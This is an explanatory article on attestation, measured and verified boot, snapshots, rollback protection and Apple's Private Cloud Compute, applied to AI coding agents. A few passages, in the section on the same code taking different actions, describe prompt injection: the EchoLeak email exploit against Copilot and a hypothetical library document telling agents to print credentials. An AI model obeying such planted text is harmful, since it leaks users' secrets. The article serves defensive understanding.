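# Attestation, verified boot and rollback for systems operated by AI agents

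## What a computer can prove about its software, and what it can undo

Attestation gives a remote party signed evidence of what software a machine has loaded. Verified boot stops a machine from starting altered software. Rollback returns files, or a whole machine, to an earlier state. Engineers developed these computer security and data storage techniques for ordinary programs, and now also apply them to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface.

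In a routine job, a developer asks a coding agent to update one library that a web service depends on, run the build, and deploy the result. The model only produces text that requests actions. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the commands and returns their output. The agent edits the file that lists the service's libraries and downloads the new version from a public registry. The download may include an install script, which typically runs with the agent's permissions. The build overwrites the previous one, and the deployment uses a stored credential to replace the program that customers are using.

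Suppose the service starts malfunctioning an hour later. The developer will want to know which harness, model and operating system were running, and how much of the result they can reverse. They will also want to know what that software was allowed to access, because an agent that could read every credential on the laptop leaves far more to check than one confined to a single folder.

Cryptographic measurement can identify the software. What the agent could touch depends on containment, the limits that the operating system enforces on files, network and processes. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, cites an evaluation in which more than 75% of maliciously crafted shell commands ran successfully on agents that had no such isolation. Undoing an agent's changes requires a copy of the earlier state.

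### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody should be able to construct two different files with the same hash. A computer can therefore check whether two copies of an entire operating system are identical by comparing their 32-byte hashes. In this field, a "measurement" is the hash of a piece of software, recorded when the machine loads it.

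The guarantee depends on the hash function resisting attack, and hash functions do weaken. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes how this happened to SHA-1, which earlier PC security chips relied on. Finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash was supposed to take at least 2^80 attempts. An attack in 2005 cut that to about 2^69, and by 2013 the estimate was about 2^61.5, roughly 370,000 times less work than the design intended.

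A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed. A digital signature also shows who approved it. The maker of a program signs the hash of a release with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the private key's owner approved exactly those bytes. The new library in the example could have a valid signature and still contain a serious bug, or a backdoor that someone planted before the maker signed it.

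Software is poorly suited to performing these checks on itself. Osborn and Challener note that malware running with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch the program off. The chain of checks therefore starts from a root of trust, which is hardware or firmware that the other checks rely on and that people accept without proof. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues apply the term to components that a manufacturer has to vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them. If a root of trust misbehaves, the checks that rely on it will not detect the problem. Designers therefore keep it small and hard to modify, which lowers the risk but does not remove it.

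### Measured boot

PCs usually keep measurements in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that is often a separate chip on the motherboard. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specification, and the current edition of its *TPM 2.0 Library* is Version 185, from March 2026. The original designers wanted the chip to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, according to Osborn and Challener, so they made it a passive chip that acts only in response to commands.

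The TPM contains special registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only "extend" a register, which replaces the old value according to this rule:

```
new register = H(old register || H(component))
```

H is the hash function and || joins the two strings end to end. Suppose a machine starts with a register of all zeros, R0, and loads three components. Each stage measures the next one before handing control to it.

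```
R1 = H(R0 || H(firmware))
R2 = H(R1 || H(bootloader))
R3 = H(R2 || H(kernel))
```

R3 now represents these three components in this order, and swapping any two would give a different value. Suppose an attacker has altered only the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system's kernel.

```
R1  = H(R0 || H(firmware))               same as before
R2' = H(R1 || H(altered bootloader))     different
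R3' = H(R2' || H(kernel))                different
```

The final value has changed even though the kernel is untouched, because each value feeds into the next. The firmware measured the altered bootloader before it ran, and the bootloader cannot remove that measurement. Arthur and Challener note in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of their guide to the TPM, that the one-way hash makes removal impossible. The bootloader could submit a false value x in place of the kernel's hash, but to reach the approved R3 it would have to find an x for which H(R2' || x) equals R3, which is computationally infeasible. Restarting the machine resets the register, but the firmware then measures the bootloader again.

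All of this depends on the first code that runs. If an attacker could replace that code, the replacement could send the TPM the hashes of the approved components and then start different software. Osborn and Challener therefore say that the first code should be completely write-protected.

A single register value also doesn't show which component changed, so the machine keeps an event log outside the TPM that lists every measurement in order. Whoever inspects the machine runs the log through the formula, checks that the result matches the register, and then examines each entry. The log can be kept in ordinary storage because a falsified log would not reproduce the register value.

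The "component" can be data as well as a program. For example, systemd, a collection of system software for Linux, measures its bootloader's configuration file and the command-line options it passes to the kernel. A system could measure an agent's harness, settings and standing instructions to the model in the same way, since they are also strings of bytes.

Measured boot records the code that is loaded and lets the machine continue starting. In verified boot, each stage checks the next and does not run altered code. Osborn and Challener call measured boot "much more comprehensive" than the signature check that Microsoft introduced with Windows 8. Its record is more comprehensive, but a machine that only measures will still start an altered bootloader, and the change has no consequence until something acts on the register. A disk-encryption key can be locked to the approved values, so that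 the disk stays unreadable after tampering, or the machine can report the values to another party.

### Remote attestation

Birkholz and colleagues divide this reporting among three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make decisions, such as whether to grant access. In the running example, the developer's machine would be the attester, and the deployment service would be the relying party, accepting new versions only from machines in an approved state. They list a similar use, in which industrial equipment such as a power grid accepts commands only from devices that comply with a policy.

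With a TPM, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the attester a nonce, a fresh random number that it uses only once.
2. Software on the attester passes the nonce to the TPM and asks for a "quote". The TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the result with a key reserved for attestation.
3. The attester sends the quote to the verifier, usually along with the event log.
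4. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine device, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements match reference values, the list of hashes it expects from approved software.
5. The verifier issues a result, and the relying party applies its own policy to that result.

One machine can act as both verifier and relying party. If they are separate, the attester can get the result from the verifier and show it to relying parties, much as a traveller shows a passport. Alternatively, the relying party can forward the attester's evidence to the verifier and receive the result, as an employer does in a background check.

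Without the nonce, a compromised machine could replay a quote that it had saved while it was still clean. The nonce shows that the TPM signed the report after the verifier asked for it, but not when the measurements inside were taken. They may come from a start-up weeks ago, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the attester's state can also change immediately after it produces the evidence. This looks like a substantial gap for a machine on which an agent installs packages several times a day. Start-up measurements cover the firmware and the kernel, but a library installed later is measured only if the running system keeps taking measurements.

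Comparing a hash with a reference value helps only if somebody knows what code the approved hash stands for. Attestation can show that particular code ran, but if an agent's operator keeps the code secret, the hash gives an outsider no reason to trust it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes a workaround in which a language model, running in isolated hardware, inspects the secret code for vulnerabilities and backdoors and issues a score tied to the code's hash. An outsider can then match the hash in the agent's attestation to the hash in the audit. This seems useful, but the outsider must trust the auditing model's judgement, and attestation offers no evidence on whether that judgement is sound.

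### Trusted execution environments

The trusted computing base of a security claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. For a claim about a program on an ordinary laptop, it includes the firmware, the bootloader and the entire kernel. In a cloud data centre it also includes the provider's software, which can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it hosts.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) shortens the list. It is a part of a machine that hardware isolates from the rest, including the machine's own operating system. In the designs that cloud providers use, the processor encrypts the environment's memory and measures its code and configuration at launch, and a signed report covers that environment alone. Some TEEs hold only selected parts of an application, while others, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole virtual machine. Forough and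 colleagues consider confidential virtual machines better suited to moving an existing agent service over intact, but their trusted computing base is larger because it includes a complete operating system. Purely cryptographic methods can also compute on data that the host cannot read, but according to the survey their overhead is two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them too slow for interactive work with large models.

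A TEE's isolation keeps the host machine and its operators from reading or altering the agent. It does not keep the agent away from the developer's files or the production service; that requires containment. Even inside a flawless TEE, a harness that holds a deployment credential can still deploy a broken program.

The boundary also excludes much of what an agent uses. Forough and colleagues sketch an arrangement for a single agent in which the attested environment contains the model, its local memory, its credentials and the checks on its tool calls, while external storage, tools and online services remain outside or only partly covered. In the dependency update, the hardware could attest to the software that requested the deployment, but not to the registry that supplied the library.

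### Copy-on-write, snapshots and transactions

Nothing described so far can bring back an overwritten file. Restoring one requires that the old data still exist somewhere. Copying everything before the agent starts would preserve it, but this is slow and wasteful if the agent then changes only a few files.

Copy-on-write avoids most of the copying. A file system stores data in blocks and keeps a table of where each block sits. To take a snapshot, a saved state that it can restore later, the system preserves the table and leaves the blocks in place. When the agent later changes a block, the system writes the new version to a free location and points the live table there, while the snapshot's table still points to the old version. If the project occupies 10 gigabytes and the agent rewrites 40 megabytes, the snapshot takes up about 40 megabytes of extra space plus some bookkeeping, and restoring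 it mostly means switching back to the old table.

A snapshot restores only what it covers. A snapshot of the project folder leaves out packages that the install script placed elsewhere on the disk, programs that are still running, and databases on other machines. Restoring it reverts everything in the folder, including any edits the developer made by hand while the agent was working. If the agent has permission to delete snapshots, it can also delete this one.

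A transaction groups changes that make sense only together, so that either all of them take effect or none do. For example, updating a library usually means changing two files, one that lists the libraries the project needs and one that records the exact versions installed. If the harness crashes between the two writes and they aren't in a transaction, the files no longer match. Systems commonly implement transactions by first writing the intended changes to a log, followed by a marker that commits them. After a crash, the system completes any changes that have the marker and discards the rest.

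The TPM validates a command before making irreversible changes, so a command that fails generally leaves the chip as it was. One exception is that a failed authorization attempt can still count towards the limit on guesses, because otherwise an attacker could keep guessing indefinitely.

### Rollback, rollback protection and compensation

Other kinds of state should never go backwards either, but the terms are easy to confuse. Rollback means restoring an earlier state after a change, while rollback protection means preventing a device from starting an older, vulnerable version of its software. This protection is necessary because an old release still carries its maker's valid signature, so an attacker can install it and exploit a flaw that the maker has since fixed. To prevent this, a device can store the lowest version number it will accept, in a place where ordinary software cannot reduce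 it.

NIST, the US standards institute, recommended such protection in its earlier guidelines for PC start-up firmware but did not require it, according to an interview in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193* with someone who worked on the guidelines. NIST's later guidelines for all of a platform's firmware cover protection against unauthorized changes, detection of those that occur, and recovery.

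Recovery and rollback protection can conflict. After a faulty system update, an administrator may be unable to reinstall the previous version because the device blocks it. Without that protection, a developer who reverses a library update also restores any security flaw the update was meant to fix.

Restoration can recover only the state that somebody saved. Suppose the faulty deployment charged some customers twice and emailed them receipts. These are external effects, meaning changes outside the machine whose state the developer can restore. Redeploying the old version stops further double charges but doesn't return the money or unsend the emails. The remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund. The customer's bank statement will show both the charge and the refund. Restoring the database to its state before the deployment could make matters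 worse by erasing the only local record of which customers need a refund.

### The same code, different actions

A measurement identifies code. This is very useful for a conventional service, because someone can study the code in advance and work out what it will do with a given request. An agent's harness has the same bytes whether the model's output makes it run the tests or delete the production database. A system can measure the model's weights too, but the model's output also depends on its input text, and often on random choices made as it generates each word.

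Forough and colleagues think agents differ from other cloud software partly because data can steer the part of the system that decides what to do. Their example is EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Because the email is data, its arrival would not have changed a hash of Copilot's program code. In the dependency update, the new library's documentation could contain a sentence telling AI agents to print their credentials, and the machine's attestation would look the same as on any other day.

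Input steers every program, and a command interpreter will run whatever script it receives. A relying party therefore learns little about the script from proof that the interpreter is genuine. Similarly, it learns little about what an agent will do from attestation of the harness alone. The script can be measured too, but an agent reads web pages, error messages and documentation that nobody has seen beforehand, so the verifier has no reference value to compare them with.

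The identity of the model is also uncertain. Many coding agents run the harness on the developer's machine and the model on a vendor's servers, which the developer's TPM cannot measure. *Who Is Behind the Harness* (2026) proposes identifying the model from its behaviour. Its system, LIDAR, gives the agent paired coding tasks and records how it uses tools, how it recovers from errors and what it leaves behind in the project. This evidence is weaker than a signature because it relies on inference, but it may be all an outsider can get. The paper also cites earlier work in which the same model behaved quite differently in different harnesses, so knowing only the model would still leave much of the agent's behaviour uncertain.

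Attestation can still cover more than the code. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs a system for a funding agency that scores proposals with a language model. Each evaluation produces a signed record linking the hash of the submission, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the output. An auditor can use the record to confirm that the approved model processed the unaltered proposal and that nobody changed the score afterwards, though Bicakci states that it does not certify a good decision. An agent that updates a library reads many inputs over many steps, and a comparable record would have to include each of them. The developer could then trace a leaked credential back to the documentation containing the request for it.

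## Verified boot on Android phones and Windows PCs

Android phones and most recent Windows PCs check part of their own software every time they start. Engineers designed these checks to stop malware that hides beneath the operating system, but the checks apply equally to anything an AI agent changes. Android checks much more of the operating system than Windows does. *Verified Boot*, part of Google's documentation for the Android Open Source Project, describes the aim as ensuring that all executed code comes from a trusted source, usually the device's manufacturer.

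### From a fixed key to the system partition

On most Android phones the chain starts with a key that the manufacturer burns into the hardware. Nobody can change it after the phone leaves the factory, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity*. The phone uses this key to check the signature on its first bootloader. That bootloader checks the next stage, and so on up to the one that loads Android.

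Android is stored in several partitions, which are separate sections of the phone's storage. The kernel is in a partition called boot, and most of the rest of Android is in two others called system and vendor. A small block of signed metadata, called vbmeta, holds the expected hashes for all of them. In the simplest arrangement in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, the last bootloader has the manufacturer's public key built in and uses it to check the signature on vbmeta. If the signature is valid, the bootloader can trust every hash in vbmeta. Vbmeta can also include a second public key and let its owner sign one particular partition. A supplier with that key could then update the partition without the manufacturer having to sign vbmeta again.

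The boot partition is small, so the bootloader reads all of it into memory, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in vbmeta. If the hashes differ, Android doesn't start. The system partition can take up several gigabytes, and hashing all of it at every start would be slow and drain the battery, so the kernel checks it in pieces using a Linux feature called dm-verity.

### How dm-verity checks one block at a time

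Suppose the system partition is 4 GiB. The manufacturer divides it into 1,048,576 blocks of 4 KiB and calculates a 32-byte hash of each. A 4 KiB block has room for 128 hashes, so the hashes fill 8,192 blocks. The manufacturer hashes those blocks in the same way and repeats the process until one block is left.

```
data                        1,048,576 blocks    4 GiB
hashes of the data              8,192 blocks    32 MiB
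hashes of those blocks             64 blocks    256 KiB
top block (64 hashes)               1 block     4 KiB
root hash                          32 bytes     in the signed vbmeta
```

The hash of the top block is the root hash. The whole tree adds about 32 MiB, or 0.8% of the partition's size.

When a program reads a data block, the kernel hashes that block and compares the result with the stored hash. It also checks the block that holds the stored hash, and continues up to the root. In this example that takes at most four hash calculations, and usually fewer, because the kernel keeps already-checked hash blocks in memory. The Android documentation describes the extra delay as fairly small compared with the time taken to read from storage.

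Suppose malware with full control of the running phone changes one byte in data block 500,000, counting from zero. The hash of that block is in hash block 3,906. When a program next reads that data block from storage, the block no longer matches its hash, and the program gets an error instead of the data. The malware could write a matching hash into block 3,906, but then that block would no longer match its own hash, which is in block 30 of the level above. Correcting block 30 causes a mismatch in the top block, and correcting the top block changes the root hash. The root hash is in vbmeta, so changing it there would invalidate the signature, and the malware doesn't have the private key to make a new one.

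The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* recommends that a phone restart as soon as it finds a bad block. The bootloader then shows a warning and, once the user dismisses it, starts Android in a mode where bad blocks produce errors but no further restarts. This gives the user a chance to copy data off the phone or install an update. Bad blocks can result from aging storage as well as from attacks. Android 7.0 and later can use error-correcting codes to rebuild some damaged blocks, and the kernel checks the rebuilt data against the same hash tree.

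dm-verity checks only what comes from storage, so it doesn't detect code that an attacker alters in memory after loading. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* also describes an option for slower devices that checks each data block only the first time the system reads it. This saves work but misses tampering that happens while the device is running.

The partition must also stay unchanged between releases. This suits an operating system that one company publishes every month or so, but not a folder in which a coding agent is working, because every edit would require a new root hash and signature.

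### Version numbers and two slots

Android's rollback protection stops an attacker from making a temporary break-in permanent. Without it, according to the Android documentation, an attacker whose kernel exploit would not survive a restart could use that exploit to install an old release, then exploit a flaw in the old release to keep control of the phone across restarts.

To prevent this, vbmeta contains a version number called a rollback index, which the manufacturer raises after fixing security flaws. The phone records the latest number in storage where it can detect tampering. It starts a release only if

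```
rollback index of the release  >=  stored rollback index
```

A phone can hold several of these numbers for different parts of the software, and the condition must be true for all of them.

Updates sometimes fail, however, and the phone then has to return to its older system. Many Android phones keep two sets of system partitions, slot A and slot B. While the phone runs from slot A, a background program writes the new release to slot B, reads it back and checks its hashes. The phone switches to slot B at the next restart. According to the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*, if several attempts to start slot B fail, the bootloader marks it as unusable and returns to slot A. Two full copies take up a lot of storage, so newer phones use copy-on-write snapshots to get much the same effect.

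If the phone raised its stored number as soon as it installed the update, slot A would become too old to start, and a failed update would leave nothing to run. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* therefore has the phone mark the new slot as successful before it raises the number. Suppose slot A holds version 42 and the update in slot B is version 43:

| Stage | Stored number | Slot A (42) | Slot B (43) |
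|---|---|---|---|
| First start of the update | 42 | can start | can start |
| The update fails | 42 | can start | marked unusable |
| The update succeeds and the phone restarts again | 43 | too old to start | can start |

The two mechanisms don't conflict, because they apply at different times. The phone can go back to the previous release while it is testing the new one, but not once the new one is confirmed to work.

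The trial is short, though. A program called update_verifier reads the updated blocks so that dm-verity checks them, then marks the slot as successful. It does this before many of Android's services start, because they could make irreversible changes that prevent a safe return to the old release. A release that starts normally and goes wrong an hour later, like the faulty deployment in the dependency update, would pass.

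After an update raises the bootloader's minimum version, the old slot is much less reliable as a fallback. Google's May 2026 update for the Pixel 10 raised that minimum, and 9to5Google quotes Google's warning that owners can no longer install and start older Android 16 builds. The inactive slot still contains the older bootloader after the update. Google had a similar problem with the Pixel 6, and told people installing Android 13 to write the new bootloader to the inactive slot as well, because otherwise the phone might not start.

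An owner can turn off most of these protections by unlocking the bootloader. The phone must first confirm that a person is physically present, usually by having them press buttons. It then erases all user data, resets the stored version numbers to zero, and shows a warning every time it starts from then on. An agent that acts only through software should not be able to unlock the bootloader, even with full control of Android.

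### Secure Boot and its keys

Windows PCs use Secure Boot, which is part of UEFI, the industry standard for PC start-up firmware. The firmware checks the signatures on firmware drivers and boot loaders before running them (Microsoft, 2025). The last to run is the Windows boot loader, which verifies and starts Windows. Windows also checks signatures on its kernel and drivers, but an ordinary installation has no equivalent of dm-verity for the whole system partition.

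Several parties share control of what Secure Boot accepts:

- The platform key typically belongs to the PC's manufacturer and sits at the top of the hierarchy.
- Key enrollment keys belong to Microsoft and the manufacturer. The holder of any one of them can sign changes to the two lists below.
- The allowed list, DB, holds the certificates behind acceptable boot software.
- The disallowed list, DBX, holds revocations, which Microsoft updates.

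A program with administrator rights in Windows therefore can't simply add its own certificate to the allowed list.

Attackers have used genuine, signed boot software with known flaws to run their own code before Windows starts. The best-known case is BlackLotus, a bootkit (malware that loads before the operating system). It can disable Microsoft's antivirus program and BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, according to Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026). The attacker typically needs administrator rights or physical access first, which makes BlackLotus less alarming for most people, but an agent running as administrator already has those rights.

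Microsoft's main remedy is to add vulnerable software to the disallowed list. This is more awkward than Android's method, where raising a version number rules out every earlier release at once. Revoking a Windows boot loader can also stop old installation and recovery disks from working.

### Replacing the 2011 certificates

Windows PCs with Secure Boot had all carried the same Microsoft certificates, which were issued in 2011 and expired in 2026. The certificate for changing the two lists expired on June 24, the one for other companies' boot software on June 27, and the one for the Windows boot loader on October 19.

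PCs without the 2023 replacement certificates still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but they no longer get security updates for the boot process, including new entries on the disallowed list. This leaves them with no protection against future bootkits like BlackLotus, although their owners may notice nothing wrong. Microsoft (2026) told administrators in May that these PCs can install the new certificates late.

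Most PCs were due to receive the replacement certificates automatically. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) quotes a Microsoft director calling the update one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across Windows. The update depended on firmware from many manufacturers, and some of it was not ready. In July Microsoft paused the update on PCs with known problems, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026).

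Some of the worst problems involved BitLocker, which can lock the disk's key to measurements that the PC records as it starts. HP acknowledged that some of its April firmware updates could corrupt one of these measurements, so that the user had to enter a recovery key at every restart. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) describes an administrator of more than 7,000 HP computers who still encountered BitLocker recovery in July with the latest firmware. Going back to the previous firmware fixed the problem on one test model. A journalist at the same site gave up on fixing a different fault in a desktop PC and replaced its motherboard.

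Microsoft's November 10 update extended the certificate replacement to more PCs, @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026) reports. Centrum.cz notes that Microsoft had not published how many PCs still lacked the new certificates, so it's hard to judge how complete the replacement is.

Fakti.bg's *Windows преминава към нова версия на Secure Boot* warns that returning to the old certificates after a PC has moved to the new boot loader will cause start-up errors. Microsoft also plans to add optional Secure Boot support in Windows 27H2 for signatures designed to resist quantum computers, with a default rollout in 2028, according to Linington's *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot*.

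A key burned permanently into a phone avoids this kind of migration, but if somebody steals the matching private key, the manufacturer can't replace the burned-in key in phones already sold.

### What survives a restart

If an agent with administrator rights makes unwanted changes, the effect of restarting the machine depends on where the changes are. The table applies when the phone's bootloader is locked and the PC's Secure Boot is on.

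| The agent's change | Android phone | Windows PC |
|---|---|---|
| Code altered only in memory | disappears | disappears |
| Boot loader replaced with unsigned code | does not start | does not start |
| Older, signed boot software installed | does not start if its version number is too low | starts unless Microsoft has revoked it |
| Ordinary system program altered on disk | reading the altered blocks fails | usually survives |
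| User files, settings, credentials and scheduled tasks | survive | survive |

The last row covers nearly everything a coding agent does in a normal day. In the dependency update, the new library, its configuration and the finished build are all ordinary files. If the library's install script created a scheduled task that copies the developer's credentials every morning, the task would still be there after the restart, and the start-up checks would all pass because they don't examine it.

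Verified boot also blocks altered software but doesn't repair it. If an agent overwrites a PC's boot loader, the PC won't start, and its owner has to restore Windows with recovery tools. Android's second slot can help if it holds a system that the phone still accepts.

One advantage of Android here is that a factory reset should return the phone to a known state, because the system partition is either intact or produces errors. The reset erases the agent's surviving changes along with all the user's data and settings. It can't retrieve a credential that the agent has already sent to someone.

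### The CrowdStrike outage

Software can pass every signature check and still disable the machine it runs on. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, a product that runs partly inside the Windows kernel to detect attacks. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

CrowdStrike had not changed Falcon's kernel driver that day, and the driver's signature was valid. The update was a genuine CrowdStrike data file of detection rules. The rules made the driver look for a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20. The driver read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

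Restarting often didn't help, because the driver loaded the same file during start-up and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected machines could not stay running long enough to download the correction. Administrators had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If BitLocker had encrypted the disk, they often had to find and type in its recovery key first.

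A second slot like Android's would have helped only if the faulty file had been part of the system partitions. Rules that a security program downloads would normally be stored with the user's data, which both slots share, so the older system would have loaded them too. An agent with administrator rights could cause the same kind of failure by editing a settings file that a driver reads at start-up, and every signature on the machine would still be valid.

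## Remote attestation in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Verified boot protects a person's own device but gives them no information about a remote server. iPhones send some AI requests to servers because the largest models don't fit on a phone. The server has to read a request to answer it, so encrypting the connection doesn't hide the text from whoever runs the server. Most AI companies only promise to handle the text carefully. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which launched in 2024, uses remote attestation to replace part of that promise. The phone doesn't send a request until the server has proved which software it is running.

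Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's first technical description of the system, explains why a promise to protect user data is weak. A new version of a service might start logging personal data by accident, and outsiders could not tell. During an outage, an administrator with broad access might copy user data while trying to make a backup.

### One request from an iPhone

When a user asks an iPhone to summarize a long email, a program on the phone first decides whether the phone's own model can do the job. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered this software and found that proofreading runs on the device, while email summarization runs on PCC. The user isn't told where a request is processed and can't restrict the phone to its local model.

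The request then goes through these steps:

1. The phone obtains a token that proves it may use PCC. Apple's identity service signs the token without seeing its contents, a technique known as a blind signature, so it can't recognize the token later. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens to use with individual requests.
2. A load balancer offers the phone a small set of servers that are probably free. It knows which model the request needs, but not who is asking.
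3. The phone checks each server's attestation. The server must have a valid certificate for its hardware, and its software measurements must match a release in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request, and encrypts the key to that request separately for each server that passed.
5. The encrypted request travels through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token but doesn't see the address.
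6. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

The phone is both the verifier and the relying party. It checks whether a server is trustworthy without querying Apple, although Apple wrote the software that makes the decision. The server keeps its decryption key in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that Apple also builds into iPhones, and nobody should be able to copy the key out. Load balancers and other supporting machines never have the key.

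### The public log of releases

If the phone checked only the signature, Apple could sign a special version of the software for one server without anyone outside the company knowing. The transparency log makes this much harder to hide, because the phone accepts only measurements that Apple has published there.

Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a hash tree, much like the one that protects Android's system partition, and the log's operator signs the root. To prove that a log with 1,024 entries includes a particular release, the operator needs to supply only ten hashes. The phone combines them with the release's hash and checks that the result equals the signed root. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

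If Apple ran a version of the software that stored prompts, it would leave permanent public evidence. Apple could still try to show one phone a different log from everyone else's. Outsiders can catch this only by comparing the signed log roots that different people receive.

Apple lets outsiders examine the software behind each hash by publishing the software image of every production release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. Servers can therefore run a release for some time before outsiders can inspect it.

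Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools the company gave researchers in October 2024. Researchers can download each release, check the log's consistency, and run the server software, with small changes to its kernel and start-up process, in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on a PCC server.

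### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system:

| Requirement | What Apple promises | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards | The server deletes each request, and its disk gets new encryption keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not just company policy | Only code that Apple signed for that server can run |
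| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff can't bypass the protections, even during an outage | The server has no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one user without attacking the whole system | Blind signatures, the outside relay, and a small set of servers for each request |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the same software is in use | Attestation, the public log and the published images |

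The first requirement depends heavily on the last. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has read. Deletion depends on the server's software, so the assurance is only as good as people's inspection of that software. The new disk keys are a useful backstop because, if a bug leaves personal data on the disk, the data becomes unreadable when the server restarts and discards the old key.

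Non-targetability limits the damage when the other protections fail. Suppose PCC had 2,000 servers and the load balancer offered 20, roughly at random, for each request. Someone who controlled one server could decrypt at most about 1% of requests and could not choose whose they were. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of the original design, notes that non-targetability also reduces the harm from hardware that leaks data.

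These restrictions make the original PCC server poorly suited to typical coding agents. An agent that updates a library has to download packages, build them and execute the result, but the server can't load new code while it is running.

### The extension to Google Cloud

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini. It also states that the most demanding requests, including those in which a model uses tools as an agent, run on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) in Google's data centres. Apple's own servers continue to handle other requests.

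Three hardware technologies replace Apple's chips on these machines:

- Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates a confidential virtual machine from its host.
- NVIDIA's confidential computing extends this protection to its Blackwell GPUs.
- Google's Titan chip provides a root of trust for the physical server and helps to check that its start-up software is intact.

AMD has its own counterpart to TDX, called SEV-SNP, which other companies use for similar services.

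Attestation of a confidential virtual machine normally leaves out the host, but a hostile host may still learn something through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or patterns of memory access. Apple therefore includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base and requires evidence about them too. This makes the trusted computing base larger than usual, but Google and Apple developed an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

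Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC. Software attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised.

MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement in June that Apple would add the full set of protections gradually during beta testing. NVIDIA said its confidential computing was already in use. Apple didn't list which other protections were active, and said it would later publish the binaries and provide research tools and access to live servers in a research mode. In July the preview was still moving towards full protection and Apple had not yet published its updated security guide, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026).

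ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, has since recorded a revised table of contents for Apple's guide, with new chapters on agents but none named after Google Cloud. Apple doesn't appear to have announced that all the protections are in place, so it is too early to assume that every request to Google's data centres receives them all.

9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) describes a prompt that asks users for permission before certain features send data to Google Cloud. The site infers that these features use the new PCC servers.

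The new chapters describe a component called PCC Agent, which coordinates tool calls across several servers. The phone checks some of these servers itself and relies on them to check the others, so an error in one server's checking code could let an unapproved server into the chain. Another component keeps a limited amount of information between requests to support longer conversations. This is a looser form of statelessness than deleting everything after each answer, but an agent that forgot the conversation at every step would be hard to use.

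### What a GPU adds to the evidence

Large models run mostly on GPUs. If only the main processor were protected, prompts and model weights would leave the protected area whenever they moved to a GPU, and would be stored unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Forough and colleagues therefore distinguish platforms that can only use a GPU from those that also extend attestation to it.

With Intel and NVIDIA hardware, the verifier receives a TDX quote covering the software in the virtual machine and a report from the GPU showing that it is genuine and in its confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted sessions only after the chain of attestations passes verification. The hardware then encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

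Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the cost on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off:

| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, well configured | under 1% |
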